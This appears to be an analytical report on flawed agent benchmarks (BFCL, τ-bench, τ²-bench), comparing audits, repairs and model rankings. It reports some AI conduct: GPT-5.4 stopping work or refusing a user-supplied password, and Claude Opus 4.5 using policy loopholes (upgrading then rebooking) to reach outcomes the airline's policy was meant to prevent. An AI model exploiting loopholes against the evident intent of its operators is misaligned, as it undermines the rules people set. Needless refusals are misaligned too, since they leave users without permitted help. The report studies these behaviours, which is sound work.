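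The maintainers added an automatic test that function descriptions have a valid format. This test would not catch the error in `close_ticket`, because "integer" is a valid type. Finding that error requires comparing the schema with the data. The titles in the release notes don't identify individual tasks, so they cannot show whether these repairs missed the defects Chen and colleagues found in 2026 or introduced them.

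The maintainers have also defended some of the imprecision. In the GitHub discussion *[BFCL] multi_turn_base_2 question clarification*, a user of the benchmark asked about a request that refers to a "document" folder when the folder's name is "documents". The maintainers replied that this was intentional, because real users speak loosely and a model could simply copy values into a call if every request spelled them out. The same request puts the file name "TeamNotes.txt" in quotation marks because the model must use it exactly. The folder's name has no quotation marks, and the maintainers expect the model to work out which folder the user means by looking through the file system.

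This defence of that task is reasonable. A model can list the folders, find "documents" and continue, which is part of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. An auditor who counted every loose phrase as a defect would exaggerate the problem. But the defence does not apply to tasks 4, 10 or 75. A model could not discover by exploring that the reference post has its phrases in a different order, that it should move a file before renaming it, or that it should drop the decimal from a tyre pressure.

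### What version 4 inherited

Version 4, which the maintainers released on 17 July 2025, kept the old multi-turn tasks alongside the new ones. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a page from a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists the base multi-turn category among version 4's tasks, and *RC-GRPO* likewise counts 200 conversations in its multi-turn part.

Version numbers don't always identify the code a researcher ran. EvalScope's *bfcl_v3* requires a BFCL package dated 27 October 2025, three months after the release of version 4. A score labelled "version 3" may therefore come from later code and data than the label suggests. Chen and colleagues say they audited BFCL-V3 but don't specify which release of the code.

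Version 4 has probably inherited many of the defects along with the tasks, but it is unknown how many of the 143 tasks are still defective. Eigen AI published its corrected tasks in its own repository, so its repairs affect the official leaderboard only if the Berkeley team adopts them.

Multi-turn tasks make up 30 percent of version 4's overall score, according to the model directory LLM Reference, so any remaining defects in them can affect that score considerably. If false failures take 10 points off a model's multi-turn score, its overall score falls by 3 points, which could be enough to drop it below a close competitor. To find out whether the defects did put models in the wrong order, Chen and colleagues ran five models on the repaired tasks.

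## The Berkeley leaderboard: how the ranking changed after repair

The five models ranked very differently on the repaired tasks than on the official leaderboard. GLM-4.6 dropped from first place to joint third, and GPT-5.2 rose from last place to tie with it. Chen and colleagues attribute these changes to the defects, and the new ranking is closer to that of human raters. But the researchers changed the scoring along with the tasks, and perhaps the models' settings too, so the defects may account for only part of the change.

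### How EigenData repaired the tasks

Language models carried out the repairs as well as the audit. To repair the schemas, an agent rewrote any function description that did not match the code and the reference trajectories, and the auditing agent checked the result. The two agents repeated this until the descriptions, code and trajectories were consistent.

To repair the code, one agent ran tests and recorded the failures. A second decided whether the function or the test was wrong, since models had written some of the tests. A third rewrote the faulty function to fit the corrected schema. The new version had to pass the original tests and extra ones with unusual inputs, such as empty arguments.

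The reference trajectories went through a similar loop, in which an agent rewrote only the faulty parts of each conversation.

This procedure makes the parts of a task consistent, but consistent parts can still be wrong. For example, Task 4, the sorting request, could be repaired in two ways that reward different posts. Chen and colleagues do not report that people checked the finished repairs, and their company has a commercial interest in showing that the repairs worked.

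### The new measure

Chen and colleagues also replaced BFCL's evaluator. Their agents wrote checking functions that examine the final state of the simulated services and should accept any valid way of reaching it. The paper reports three basic measures:

- *Config Match* checks the model's function names and parameters against the reference.
- *Key Function* checks that the model made the most important calls.
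- *LLM-as-Judge* asks another language model whether the run was correct.

A run passes the strictest measure, *All Three*, only if it passes each of the basic measures. On average, the five models pass 49 to 57 percent of tasks on each basic measure, but only 33.6 percent on All Three.

The definition of Config Match is unclear. The paper's results section defines it as a comparison of the model's calls with the reference, but the introduction lists a check that the final database is correct. If Config Match compares calls, it can still fail a model that reached the right result through different calls, which is one of the faults the new evaluator was supposed to remove.

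### The three rankings

The original scores come from the official leaderboard, and the human pass rates come from a separate study by Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Original score (%) | Repaired tasks, All Three (%) | Human pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 63.12 | 42.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 61.37 | 38.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.12 | 32.5 | 65.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.00 | 32.5 | 54.8 |
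| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.88 | 22.5 | 23.3 |

Kendall's rank correlation between the original order and the human order is only 0.2, because six pairs of models are in the same order and four are reversed. The repaired scores put nine pairs in the human order and tie the tenth, GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6. This raises the correlation to 0.9 by the simple formula, or to 9/√(10 × 9), about 0.95, by the usual version for rankings with ties.

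All four reversed pairs involve GLM-4.6 or GPT-5.2. The leaderboard ranks GLM-4.6 above Gemini-3-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek above GPT-5.2. The other three models are in the same order in every column, so the evidence that the original benchmark distorted the ranking depends on two models.

The agreement with the human order also depends on the measure:

| Measure on the repaired tasks | GPT-5.2 (%) | GLM-4.6 (%) | Correlation with human order |
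|---|---|---|---|
| Config Match | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0.95 |
| Key Function | 54.0 | 58.5 | 0.6 |
| LLM-as-Judge | 45.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Config Match and Key Function | 40.0 | 39.5 | 1.0 |
| All Three | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0.95 |

GLM-4.6 ranks second on Key Function, ahead of Claude-4.5-Sonnet. But on every measure, Gemini-3-Pro ranks above GLM-4.6, and GPT-5.2 ranks above DeepSeek, so these two reversals of the leaderboard's order do not depend on the choice of measure.

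### What changed besides the defects

The repaired scores come from the 200 base conversations, while the original column averages all four multi-turn categories, or 800 tasks. GPT-5.2's original score of 28.12 percent is impossible on 200 tasks, where every score is a multiple of 0.5, but it matches 225 passes out of 800. LLM Reference, which records the official entries, lists the same figure as the model's multi-turn score. Chen and colleagues therefore did not rerun 600 of the 800 tasks behind the original column, including 400 in which the model at some point lacks a function or a piece of information.

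The scoring also became stricter, which probably explains much of the drop in scores. GLM-4.6 lost 35.5 points and three other models lost between 20 and 24, while GPT-5.2 gained 4.4. If the repairs had mainly removed false failures and nothing else had changed, scores should have risen, but the repairs may also have removed some false passes. Using only the base category probably did not cause the drop, because most models score higher on it than on the others. In tests by Kovalenko and Redchych, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.5 percent on the base tasks and 64.9 percent across all four categories.

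The models' settings may also have differed. According to LLM Reference, the leaderboard ran GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 in function-calling mode, which passes the tools through a dedicated interface, and DeepSeek in prompt mode, which describes the tools in ordinary text. It lists both GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek as reasoning before they answered. Chen and colleagues do not give the calling mode or reasoning settings for their own runs. They call their model DeepSeek-V3.2, whereas the leaderboard entry is for V3.2-Exp, an experimental version.

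No published run uses BFCL's original evaluator on the repaired tasks, or the new measure, All Three, on the original tasks. The effect of the repairs therefore cannot be separated from the effect of the new measure in the published results.

### Whether the defects are large enough to explain the gap

GLM-4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 39.9 points on the leaderboard. If the two models were equally good on sound tasks, and all four categories had the base category's defect rate of 71.5 percent, GLM-4.6 would have to score about 56 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the defective tasks (39.9/0.715). If both models passed 70 percent of the sound tasks, GPT-5.2 would have passed 11 percent of the defective ones and GLM-4.6 67 percent.

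So the defects would have to ruin most of GPT-5.2's runs while hardly affecting GLM-4.6. This seems unlikely, because many of the defects matter only when a model makes an unusual call, such as one for the last zero lines of a file.

A smaller effect is much more plausible. When 71.5 percent of tasks are defective, a model can overtake a better one if it leads by 0.4 points on those tasks for every point it trails on the rest. The defects could therefore have put GLM-4.6 ahead of Gemini-3-Pro, which it led by less than 5 points, without explaining why GPT-5.2 came last.

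A stricter review of the same benchmark, Liu and Han's *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), found far fewer defects. They confirmed 31 bad items by hand among the 800 multi-turn tasks, five of them in the base category. Task 4 is on both their list and Chen and colleagues'. The counts do not conflict, because Liu and Han mostly checked a shortlist of 151 tasks that every strong model had failed. Such tasks cannot change the order of those models, so if defects caused the inversions, they did so through tasks that some strong models passed and others failed. Liu and Han's search would miss most of the defective tasks of that kind.

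### The human study

The human annotators judged runs on new tasks, not on the 200 repaired ones. They chose some of the repaired services and wrote multi-turn requests for them with help from a language model. Each model received the same sequence of messages, and the annotators marked each run pass or fail according to whether it did what the user wanted. They had no reference trajectories, so they could accept any valid solution.

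This makes the study a useful independent measure of how well the models use tools. It does not show which verdicts on the original tasks were wrong, because the annotators did not look at those runs. The paper also does not report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed.

Each model received only 40 to 43 verdicts. GPT-5.2 passed 26 of 40 and GLM-4.6 passed 23 of 42, a difference of 10 percentage points with a 95 percent interval from about −11 to 31. If GLM-4.6 were actually better than GPT-5.2, the original leaderboard's correlation with the human order would be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

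A simple test that treats the samples as independent finds significant differences in five of the ten pairs. DeepSeek is worse than each of the other four models, and GLM-4.6 is worse than Gemini-3-Pro, although this last difference would not be significant after correcting for ten comparisons. A paired test might find more differences, since the models received the same requests, but the paper gives only totals. The strongest evidence against the leaderboard's order is therefore that GPT-5.2 scored 17 points lower than DeepSeek on the leaderboard but 42 points higher with the human raters, a lead far too large to be due to chance.

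The gap between a model's leaderboard score and its human pass rate is weak evidence of defects, because the human study used different tasks and a more lenient standard. GPT-5.2's leaderboard score was 36.9 points below its human pass rate, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that defects penalised it. On the repaired tasks, its score is still 32.5 points below. Gemini-3-Pro's gap grew from 17 to 38 points after the repair.

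### Other explanations for GPT-5.2's score

GPT-5.2's low score is specific to the multi-turn tasks. According to LLM Reference, the same leaderboard entry scored 75.5 percent on web search, close to GLM-4.6's 77.5 percent, and about 82 percent on one group of single-turn tests. Something about BFCL's scripted conversations seems to have lowered its multi-turn score.

One likely cause is that the model stopped to ask questions or ended its work early. Liu and Han found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. It scored 34.0 percent on the 800 original tasks, below open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters. They added a short instruction telling it to act once it had enough information and not to ask questions or refuse. Its score rose by 16.0 points in the missing-function category, 13.5 in the missing-parameter category and 23.5 on 153 base tasks. The tasks and the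 evaluator, including their defects, were unchanged.

The researchers examined 83 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed without the instruction and passed with it. In about 55 percent of them, the model had originally asked a question, received the missing information and later stopped making calls. In one example, it asked which stock the user meant, got the answer and handled the next two turns correctly. It then made no calls for three turns in which the user wanted it to buy another stock, check the order and send a message. With the instruction, it still asked about the stock but completed the later turns. In a few other cases, the model had originally refused to use a password that the user had pasted into the conversation, while the reference trajectory used it.

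Some of the behaviour that lowered the score was correct. Liu and Han compared 223 pairs of turns in which the same request appears once in full and once without a function or value the model needs. GPT-5.4 tried to make the requested kind of change on 83.4 percent of the complete turns and did not try on 78.0 percent of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7 percent was the highest of seven models, though several others were within a few points. But BFCL's scoring of the incomplete versions put GPT-5.4 sixth, because the evaluator skips the turn where something is missing and gives no credit for asking. The added instruction made the model act more often on both kinds of turn and did not measurably improve its average.

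These findings may not carry over fully to GPT-5.2, which Liu and Han did not test. The instruction also changed several behaviours at once, so the gain did not come only from asking fewer questions. Kovalenko and Redchych tested the effect of questions more directly by adding a scripted user to BFCL who can answer them. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, but most other models' scores changed little. Their test did not include an OpenAI model.

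If GPT-5.2 behaves like GPT-5.4, the leaderboard underrated it, as Chen and colleagues argue. But the cause would be a fixed script that cannot answer a question or prompt the model to continue, and correcting the schemas, code and references would not have fixed that.

A low reasoning setting could also have hurt GPT-5.2. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the default reasoning effort as "none", and the leaderboard entry does not mention a higher setting. GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek both ran with reasoning. On a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks, Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* reports a score of 67.7 percent for the model at its highest effort. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2*, which does not name an effort level, reports 60.3 percent. That 7.4-point difference would move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, but it is far smaller than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6.

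Calls can also be missed by the adapter, the software that formats the tools for the model and extracts calls from its output. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on BFCL with two different adapters. The model scored 0 percent on both simple calls and a sample of the base multi-turn tasks with one adapter, and 96 and 19 percent with the other. The first adapter had failed to recognise calls that the model wrote in a different format.

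A total failure of this kind cannot explain GPT-5.2's result, since the model did well on other parts of BFCL. A fault that appears only in long conversations is still possible, but nobody seems to have reported one.

### How to isolate the effect of the defects

No outside group appears to have reported results on Eigen AI's corrected tasks. Repeating the original study would still not separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the new measure. A better experiment would keep each model's version, calling mode and reasoning setting constant, run all five models on both the original and the repaired base tasks, and score every run with both BFCL's evaluator and All Three.

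| | BFCL's evaluator | All Three |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Starting point | Shows the effect of the new measure |
| Repaired tasks | Shows the effect of the repairs | Both changes together |

The defects would explain the change in ranking if GPT-5.2 overtook DeepSeek only after the repairs, with BFCL's evaluator unchanged, but not if it was already ahead on the original tasks with these settings. Some repairs change how the evaluator works, for example by accepting a file's move and rename in either order, and these would need a separate comparison.

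Each model would have to be run several times on the corrected schemas and functions, because verdicts can change from one run to the next. Kovalenko and Redchych found that between 22 and 147 of 800 verdicts changed when they reran the same open model under conditions that made no measurable difference to its score.

A quicker check, which needs no new runs, is to compare the gap between GLM-4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the flagged tasks with the gap on the unflagged ones. Chen and colleagues flagged 143 of the 200 base tasks, and the original results on the other 57 should be mostly sound. The comparison requires task-level results for both models. Possible sources are AIMS and the official repository's verdicts on 109 models, which *BenchScope* (2026) uses.

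The standard error of the gap on 57 tasks would be at most about 9 points, so a 40-point lead would be easy to see. If GLM-4.6 led by that much on the unflagged tasks too, the defects Chen and colleagues list could not be the main reason for its lead. If it led only on the flagged tasks, the defects would be the most likely explanation, although those tasks might also be harder or involve different services.

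## τ-bench: wrong reference actions in the airline and retail tasks

An audit of τ-bench found wrong reference actions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and two teams relied on it to deal with the errors. After Amazon researchers repaired the tasks, GPT-5 rose from last to first among three models on the airline set. Princeton researchers instead deleted the faulty airline tasks, which hardly changed the order of 13 agents.

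### What the Amazon audit changed

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) present a safeguard that makes agents check more carefully before they change data. To test it on sound tasks, they reviewed all of τ-bench by hand and published a repaired version, τ-Bench Verified.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 |
| Wrong or incomplete reference actions | 24 (48%) | 18 (16%) |
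| Customer instructions too vague | 31 (62%) | 53 (46%) |

A task can have both faults, so the number of defective tasks is between 31 and 50 in the airline set and between 53 and 71 in the retail set.

One vague instruction tells the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two on file. The evaluator accepts only one of them, so an agent can fail because the simulated customer chose the other. Cuadron and colleagues added the missing details to such instructions.

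Some references contain a wrong value. One airline reference books seats for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, but the customer's instructions name Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Another charges for two checked bags that should have been free. Other references leave out the required action. For example, a customer asks to move a trip to new dates, but the reference contains no calls. Several references cancel a booking before the agent could have checked that the policy allows it.

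In other tasks, the reference is only one of several valid answers. In one, a customer asks for the second-cheapest flight and two itineraries qualify, but the original evaluator accepts only one. τ-Bench Verified lists several acceptable sequences of calls for such tasks.

τ²-bench took over the airline and retail tasks with these errors still in them, according to Cuadron and colleagues. Amazon later released a corrected version of that benchmark too, called τ²-Bench Verified, and the benchmark's maintainers made their own corrections in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench. A score on "the τ-bench airline tasks" is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is known.

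### An exchange for the same item

One retail customer wants to exchange a delivered item for the cheapest version available. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product. The reference calls the exchange tool with these values:

| | Item to return | Item to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 8069050545 | 8069050545 |
| Corrected reference | 8069050545 | 3609437808 |

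If the tool accepts the original call, the database records an exchange of the item for itself. An agent that follows the policy and orders item 3609437808 then fails because it leaves a different record, while one that enters the same number twice passes, even though it has broken the rule and the customer gets nothing new. If the tool rejects the original call, the reference actions leave the database unchanged, so the agent that follows the policy still fails.

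This is an *annotation conflict*, in which the reference includes an action that the written rules forbid under any reading. The annotator may have looked up the cheapest option without excluding the one the customer already owned. The same mistake appears in two other retail tasks, one about an e-reader and one about a pair of boots.

### Corrections that may not help

Some of the corrections should not affect any verdict. In five of the 18 retail tasks, Cuadron and colleagues added other sequences in which an agent could make the same changes. In one, the customer wants two orders cancelled, and the original reference cancels them in a fixed sequence. τ-bench already accepts the reverse sequence because it compares final database states, which are the same either way. In two more retail tasks, the correction only replaces a lookup or removes a calculation, neither of which changes the data.

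A few of the airline corrections may be wrong. In one task, a customer has more than one flight on the same day and the agent has to find out which booking to cancel. The original reference cancels a particular booking. The corrected one only looks up the customer's details, because the agent should not choose a booking in advance. But if the evaluator still compares final databases, an agent that asks the customer and then cancels the right booking will now fail. Another correction has the same problem, since it removes a cancellation and an upgrade because the customer has to see the flight durations first, but does not include the changes the customer then chooses.

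In a third task, the customer says that someone already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original reference, the agent looks up the booking but does not cancel it, while in the corrected one the agent cancels it. But for another task, Cuadron and colleagues cite a rule that agents must confirm a booking is eligible before cancelling it, for instance because the customer has insurance or booked within the last 24 hours. The customer's claim about a phone call does not show that either condition is met, so the original reference may have been right. Two other corrections depend on a disputed rule about compensation for delays.

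The audit's counts therefore overstate the number of tasks with wrong verdicts in some places, and τ-Bench Verified probably contains some new errors.

### Scores before and after the repair

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, without the safeguard, and averaged three runs. Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer throughout.

| Model | Airline, original (%) | Airline, repaired (%) | Retail, original (%) | Retail, repaired (%) |
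|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

In the airline set, GPT-5 overtook the other two models, so two of the three pairs of models changed order. In the retail set, Claude overtook GPT-5 by only 0.9 points, which is far too little to show which model is better.

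The original airline scores did not establish a ranking, because leads of 2 to 6 points are well within the error of a 50-task benchmark. The change after the repair is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5 went from 4.0 points behind Qwen to 20.4 points ahead, and variation between runs gives that 24.4-point shift a standard error of at most about 8 points. The repaired airline scores match three runs of 49 tasks but not three runs of 50, so one task seems to be missing, but its absence would change a score by less than 2 points.

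The repair both corrected reference actions and reworded instructions, however, and the results do not separate the two effects. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points across the airline set. If the whole gain had come from the 24 tasks with corrected references, GPT-5 would have had to improve by about 70 points on those tasks, from solving at most 30 percent of them to solving nearly all. More likely, some of the gain came from the reworded instructions. More detailed instructions can remove false failures, but some of the gain may also reflect easier tasks, because the simulated customer now gives the agent information that it would otherwise have had to ask for.

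### Whether the errors cap scores and hide differences

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped airline scores at roughly 70 percent and retail scores at around 92 percent. They argue that this also blurred the differences between models. The caps correspond to about 15 impossible airline tasks and nine impossible retail tasks. The retail figure is plausible, since 18 retail tasks were corrected and seven of those corrections should not affect verdicts, which leaves 11.

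If impossible tasks were the only problem, the original scores would be roughly the repaired scores multiplied by 0.70 or 0.92.

| Model | Airline, predicted (%) | Airline, actual (%) | Retail, predicted (%) | Retail, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 51 | 76 | 73 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 41 | 49 | 62 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 55 | 45 | 75 | 77 |

The retail predictions are all within about 3 points of the original scores, so a cap of 92 percent explains them reasonably well. In the airline set, a cap explains only Claude's score. GPT-5 originally scored 10 points lower than predicted, and Qwen scored 8 points higher. Impossible tasks alone cannot reverse a ranking, so the reversal in the airline set must have come from something that affected the models unequally, such as the reworded instructions or reference actions that happened to match Qwen's choices.

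The evidence that the errors hid differences between models is mixed. In the airline set, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 6.0 to 20.4 points after the repair. In the retail set it grew only from 12.8 to 15.4 points, and the top two models moved closer together. With the safeguard on, the airline gap shrank from 7.3 to 3.8 points. Cuadron and colleagues write that the safeguard's benefit is consistently larger on the repaired tasks, but this is true in only four of their six comparisons. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the benefit fell from 17.3 to 3.1 points.

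### The same agents on 50 tasks and on 26

Deleting the faulty tasks avoids the problem of reworded instructions, because the remaining tasks are unchanged. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped the 24 airline tasks that the Amazon audit had flagged and ran each of the other 26 five times.

Their group at Princeton publishes results for both sets on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 13 agents on all 50 tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents on the 26 remaining tasks. The reasons it gives for dropping tasks include expected values of the wrong type and requests that are impossible because they refer to past dates.

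Readers can match the agents across the two lists using the reliability measures printed beside each score. Every agent scores higher on the smaller set, by 10.8 to 24.7 points, and the stronger agents mostly gain more. The gap between the best and worst agent grows from 37.5 to 51.0 points, which supports the claim that the errors shrink the differences between agents' scores.

The order of the agents is nearly the same. Three of the 78 pairs of agents switch order, so Kendall's rank correlation is (75 − 3)/78 = 0.92.

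| Pair that changed order | Lead on 50 tasks | Lead on 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro over the agent in second place | 0.4 points | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest effort over the agent in sixth place | 2.0 points | −4.6 points |
| The agent in eighth place over the agent in ninth | 1.6 points | −3.0 points |

All three pairs were close to begin with, and 26 tasks are too few to show which agent in each pair is better. Five runs per task give 130 runs, so the new leads amount to three, six and four runs. A score near 50 percent has a standard error of almost 10 points on 26 independent tasks, compared with about 7 on 50 tasks. Repeating each task five times reduces the effect of variation between runs but does not make up for the small number of different tasks.

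Later results on the same 26 tasks show that the scores are unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to have scored 65.4 percent earlier, but *Provider: Google*, another page of the leaderboard, lists it at 59.0 percent. This 6.4-point drop is larger than any of the three new leads.

A correlation of 0.92 also overstates the agreement, because the 26 sound tasks make up more than half of the full 50. Comparing the 26 sound tasks with the 24 faulty ones avoids this overlap. The scores on the two lists convert to whole numbers of passes consistent with a single set of runs, so subtracting each agent's passes on the sound tasks from its passes on all 50 gives its record on the faulty ones. The agents passed 10 to 35 percent of runs on the faulty tasks and 32 to 83 percent on the sound tasks. Eleven pairs of agents are in opposite orders on the two sets and one pair is tied on the faulty tasks, which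 gives a correlation of about 0.71.

So the stronger agents usually did better on the faulty tasks too, which is why removing those tasks, 48 percent of the total, left the ranking mostly unchanged. The main exception was GPT-5.2 at its highest effort, which came second on the faulty tasks, with 34 percent, but sixth on the sound ones. The agent that overtook it when the faulty tasks were removed had passed 25 percent of the faulty runs. GPT-5.2 trailed that agent by 4.6 points on the 26 sound tasks, so it needed a lead of about 5 points on the 24 faulty ones (4.6 × 26/24) to rank higher overall, and it had a lead of 9.

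These figures also fit the estimated cap of 70 percent. If 15 of the 24 faulty tasks were impossible, no agent could pass more than nine of them (37.5 percent), and the best agent passed 35.0 percent.

Princeton's results suggest that wrong reference actions alone need not change model rankings much, even when they affect nearly half of a benchmark. This is consistent with Amazon's results, because the two teams tested mostly different models and only Amazon changed the tasks.

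The errors can also distort other measurements. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task and compared the answers with the verdicts. An agent that solves a task, reports high confidence and then fails because of a wrong reference will look overconfident. On the clean set, most agents' confidence matched their results better. Princeton HAL gives GPT-5.2 at its highest effort a calibration score of 0.68 on all 50 tasks and 0.81 on the 26 clean tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this improvement could come from a higher pass rate, since an overconfident agent looks better calibrated on any set of tasks that it passes more often.

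### An agent that does nothing

Under Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmarks, only successful runs should pass. They tested an agent that returns empty replies on the airline tasks, and it passed 19 of 50 (38 percent).

An agent that does nothing can pass some airline tasks because many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, so the correct reference makes no changes, and replaying it leaves the database as it started. An agent that does nothing leaves the same database and gets r_action = 1. If the task also has no required text to check for, r_output is 1 and the reward is 1 × 1 = 1, a pass.

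Most of these references may be correct. The fault is in the evaluator, which cannot distinguish an agent that reads the policy, refuses and explains why from one that never answers. Someone has to read the conversation to find these false passes, as reviewers of τ²-bench later did.

A reference that is empty by mistake causes both false passes and false failures. In the task where the customer wants to move a trip to new dates, an agent that does nothing can pass, while an agent that makes the requested change fails.

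Four of the 13 agents on Princeton's 50-task list score lower than the silent agent, as do half of the 26 entries on *TAU-bench Airline*, an older Princeton leaderboard based on single runs, whose top score is 56 percent. An agent that tries to help and makes a mistake can therefore rank below one that does not try. A score of 36 percent on this benchmark does not show that an agent can do any of the work, unless the tasks it passed include some that require a change.

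Deleting the faulty tasks makes this problem worse. Only four of the 24 references that Cuadron and colleagues corrected originally left the database unchanged, so at least 15 of the silent agent's 19 passes must be among the 26 tasks that Princeton kept. It would score at least 58 percent on those tasks, more than five of the 13 agents on the clean list, including the one using Claude 3.5 Haiku (42.3 percent).

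The smaller, clean set therefore also tests a different mix of skills. In at least 58 percent of its tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, compared with about 17 percent of the deleted tasks according to their original reference actions. Agents may score higher on the clean set partly because a larger share of its tasks are requests the agent should refuse and a smaller share are complicated bookings.

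Amazon's repair would have left the silent agent's score about the same, because Cuadron and colleagues added changes to the four references that had none but removed every change from four others. Each of these tasks would need another condition to fail the silent agent, such as requiring the reply to say that the airline cannot cancel the booking. A text search for that statement could reject a refusal worded differently, so a person or a judging model would probably need to read the reply.

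## τ²-bench and τ³-bench: policies that allow more than one right action

When the Amazon researchers corrected τ-bench's references, they assumed that the airline's policy determines what an agent should do. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, tested this assumption on τ²-bench, which inherited the airline and retail tasks. Cao judged that in seven of the 50 airline tasks, the written policy supports more than one action but the evaluator accepts only one. GPT-5 lost more points on these tasks than two other models did, but the tasks did not change the order of the three. The benchmark's maintainers have since revised all seven tasks in τ³-bench without changing the policy.

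### Loopholes and annotation conflicts

Cao, a researcher at the travel-technology company Amadeus, defines a *policy loophole* as a point where the policy is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, so that a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. The reference contains only one of these actions, so an agent that chooses another fails. Replacing the reference fixes an annotation conflict, such as the retail exchange of an item for itself, but fixing a loophole requires a clearer policy or an evaluator that accepts several outcomes.

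Cao began the audit by reading the policies clause by clause, with AI tools suggesting possible ambiguities. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases, combined clearly with other clauses and avoided unstated assumptions. Cao then examined runs on tasks that agents had failed. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear, and a competent human could have made the same decision.

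GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times, for 1,968 runs in all. Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Loopholes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not cover the situation | 4 | Whether an agent may cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not change |
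| A clause omits a borderline case | 6 | Whether a customer who keeps a delayed booking can get compensation |
| A rule depends on something undefined | 4 | When the 24 hours for free cancellation begin |
| Clear rules may or may not combine | 3 | Whether upgrading a ticket makes its flights changeable |
| Two clear rules conflict | 0 | None (Cao reclassified the only candidate as an annotation conflict) |

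Reading the policies revealed all 17 loopholes, and the runs confirmed five of them. The count depends on how finely an auditor divides the problems. For example, two of the five confirmed loopholes concern the same question about the same compensation clause.

### Upgrading a ticket in order to change the flight

Under the airline's policy, agents cannot modify basic-economy flights, but all reservations "can change cabin without changing the flights". In task 32, Ivan Rossi has a basic-economy booking for three people from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami. He wants a nonstop flight on the same day and is willing to upgrade to economy if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy. An agent could first upgrade the booking to economy and then change the flights.

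The policy permits each step but does not specify whether the original restriction still applies after an upgrade. The phrase about not changing the flights is also unclear. It could rule out a later flight change or just mean that a customer can change cabin and keep the same flights.

In the reference trajectory for task 32, the agent upgrades the booking and then changes the flight. In task 45, a customer with a basic-economy ticket and a family emergency wants a refund, then a later flight, then insurance, and the reference agent refuses all three. GPT-5 and Kimi each used the upgrade in one run of task 45 and failed. In task 32, Kimi instead treated the restriction as still applying after an upgrade, and failed there too.

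Each model also failed task 32 once by putting the upgrade and the new flight into a single call. Cao says the final state is the same, but the two methods probably leave different records, perhaps of the payments, because a state comparison would have passed identical databases. In τ-Bench Verified, Cuadron and colleagues accept both methods. But the single call is harder to defend under the policy, because the booking is still basic economy when the agent changes its flights.

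### The Claude Opus 4.5 case

Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes the same workaround. A customer wanted to move a basic-economy flight by two days, and the expected action in τ²-bench was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that it could upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. Anthropic called this solution legitimate and wrote that the model failed the task because its way of helping was "unanticipated".

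The solution is defensible under the policy as written. But Anthropic's explanation is incomplete, because the reference for task 32 uses the same two steps. The benchmark's designers had anticipated the workaround in that task, even though they expected a refusal in another.

Anthropic's system card, a technical document about the model, describes the behaviour less favourably, calling the workaround a loophole that leads to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The model also used a second loophole, cancelling a basic-economy booking and making a new one. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the system card, points out that Anthropic does not state in the card whether it approves of the behaviour.

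The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic added policy text explaining that the airline wanted to prevent every route to a modification. This suggests that the model failed because of how the policy was worded, not because it couldn't follow the policy. Under the original wording, the model was wrongly marked as failing, even if a real airline would have wanted it to refuse.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and tested three models on both versions.

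| Model | Original airline tasks (%) | Corrected airline tasks (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 14.9 |

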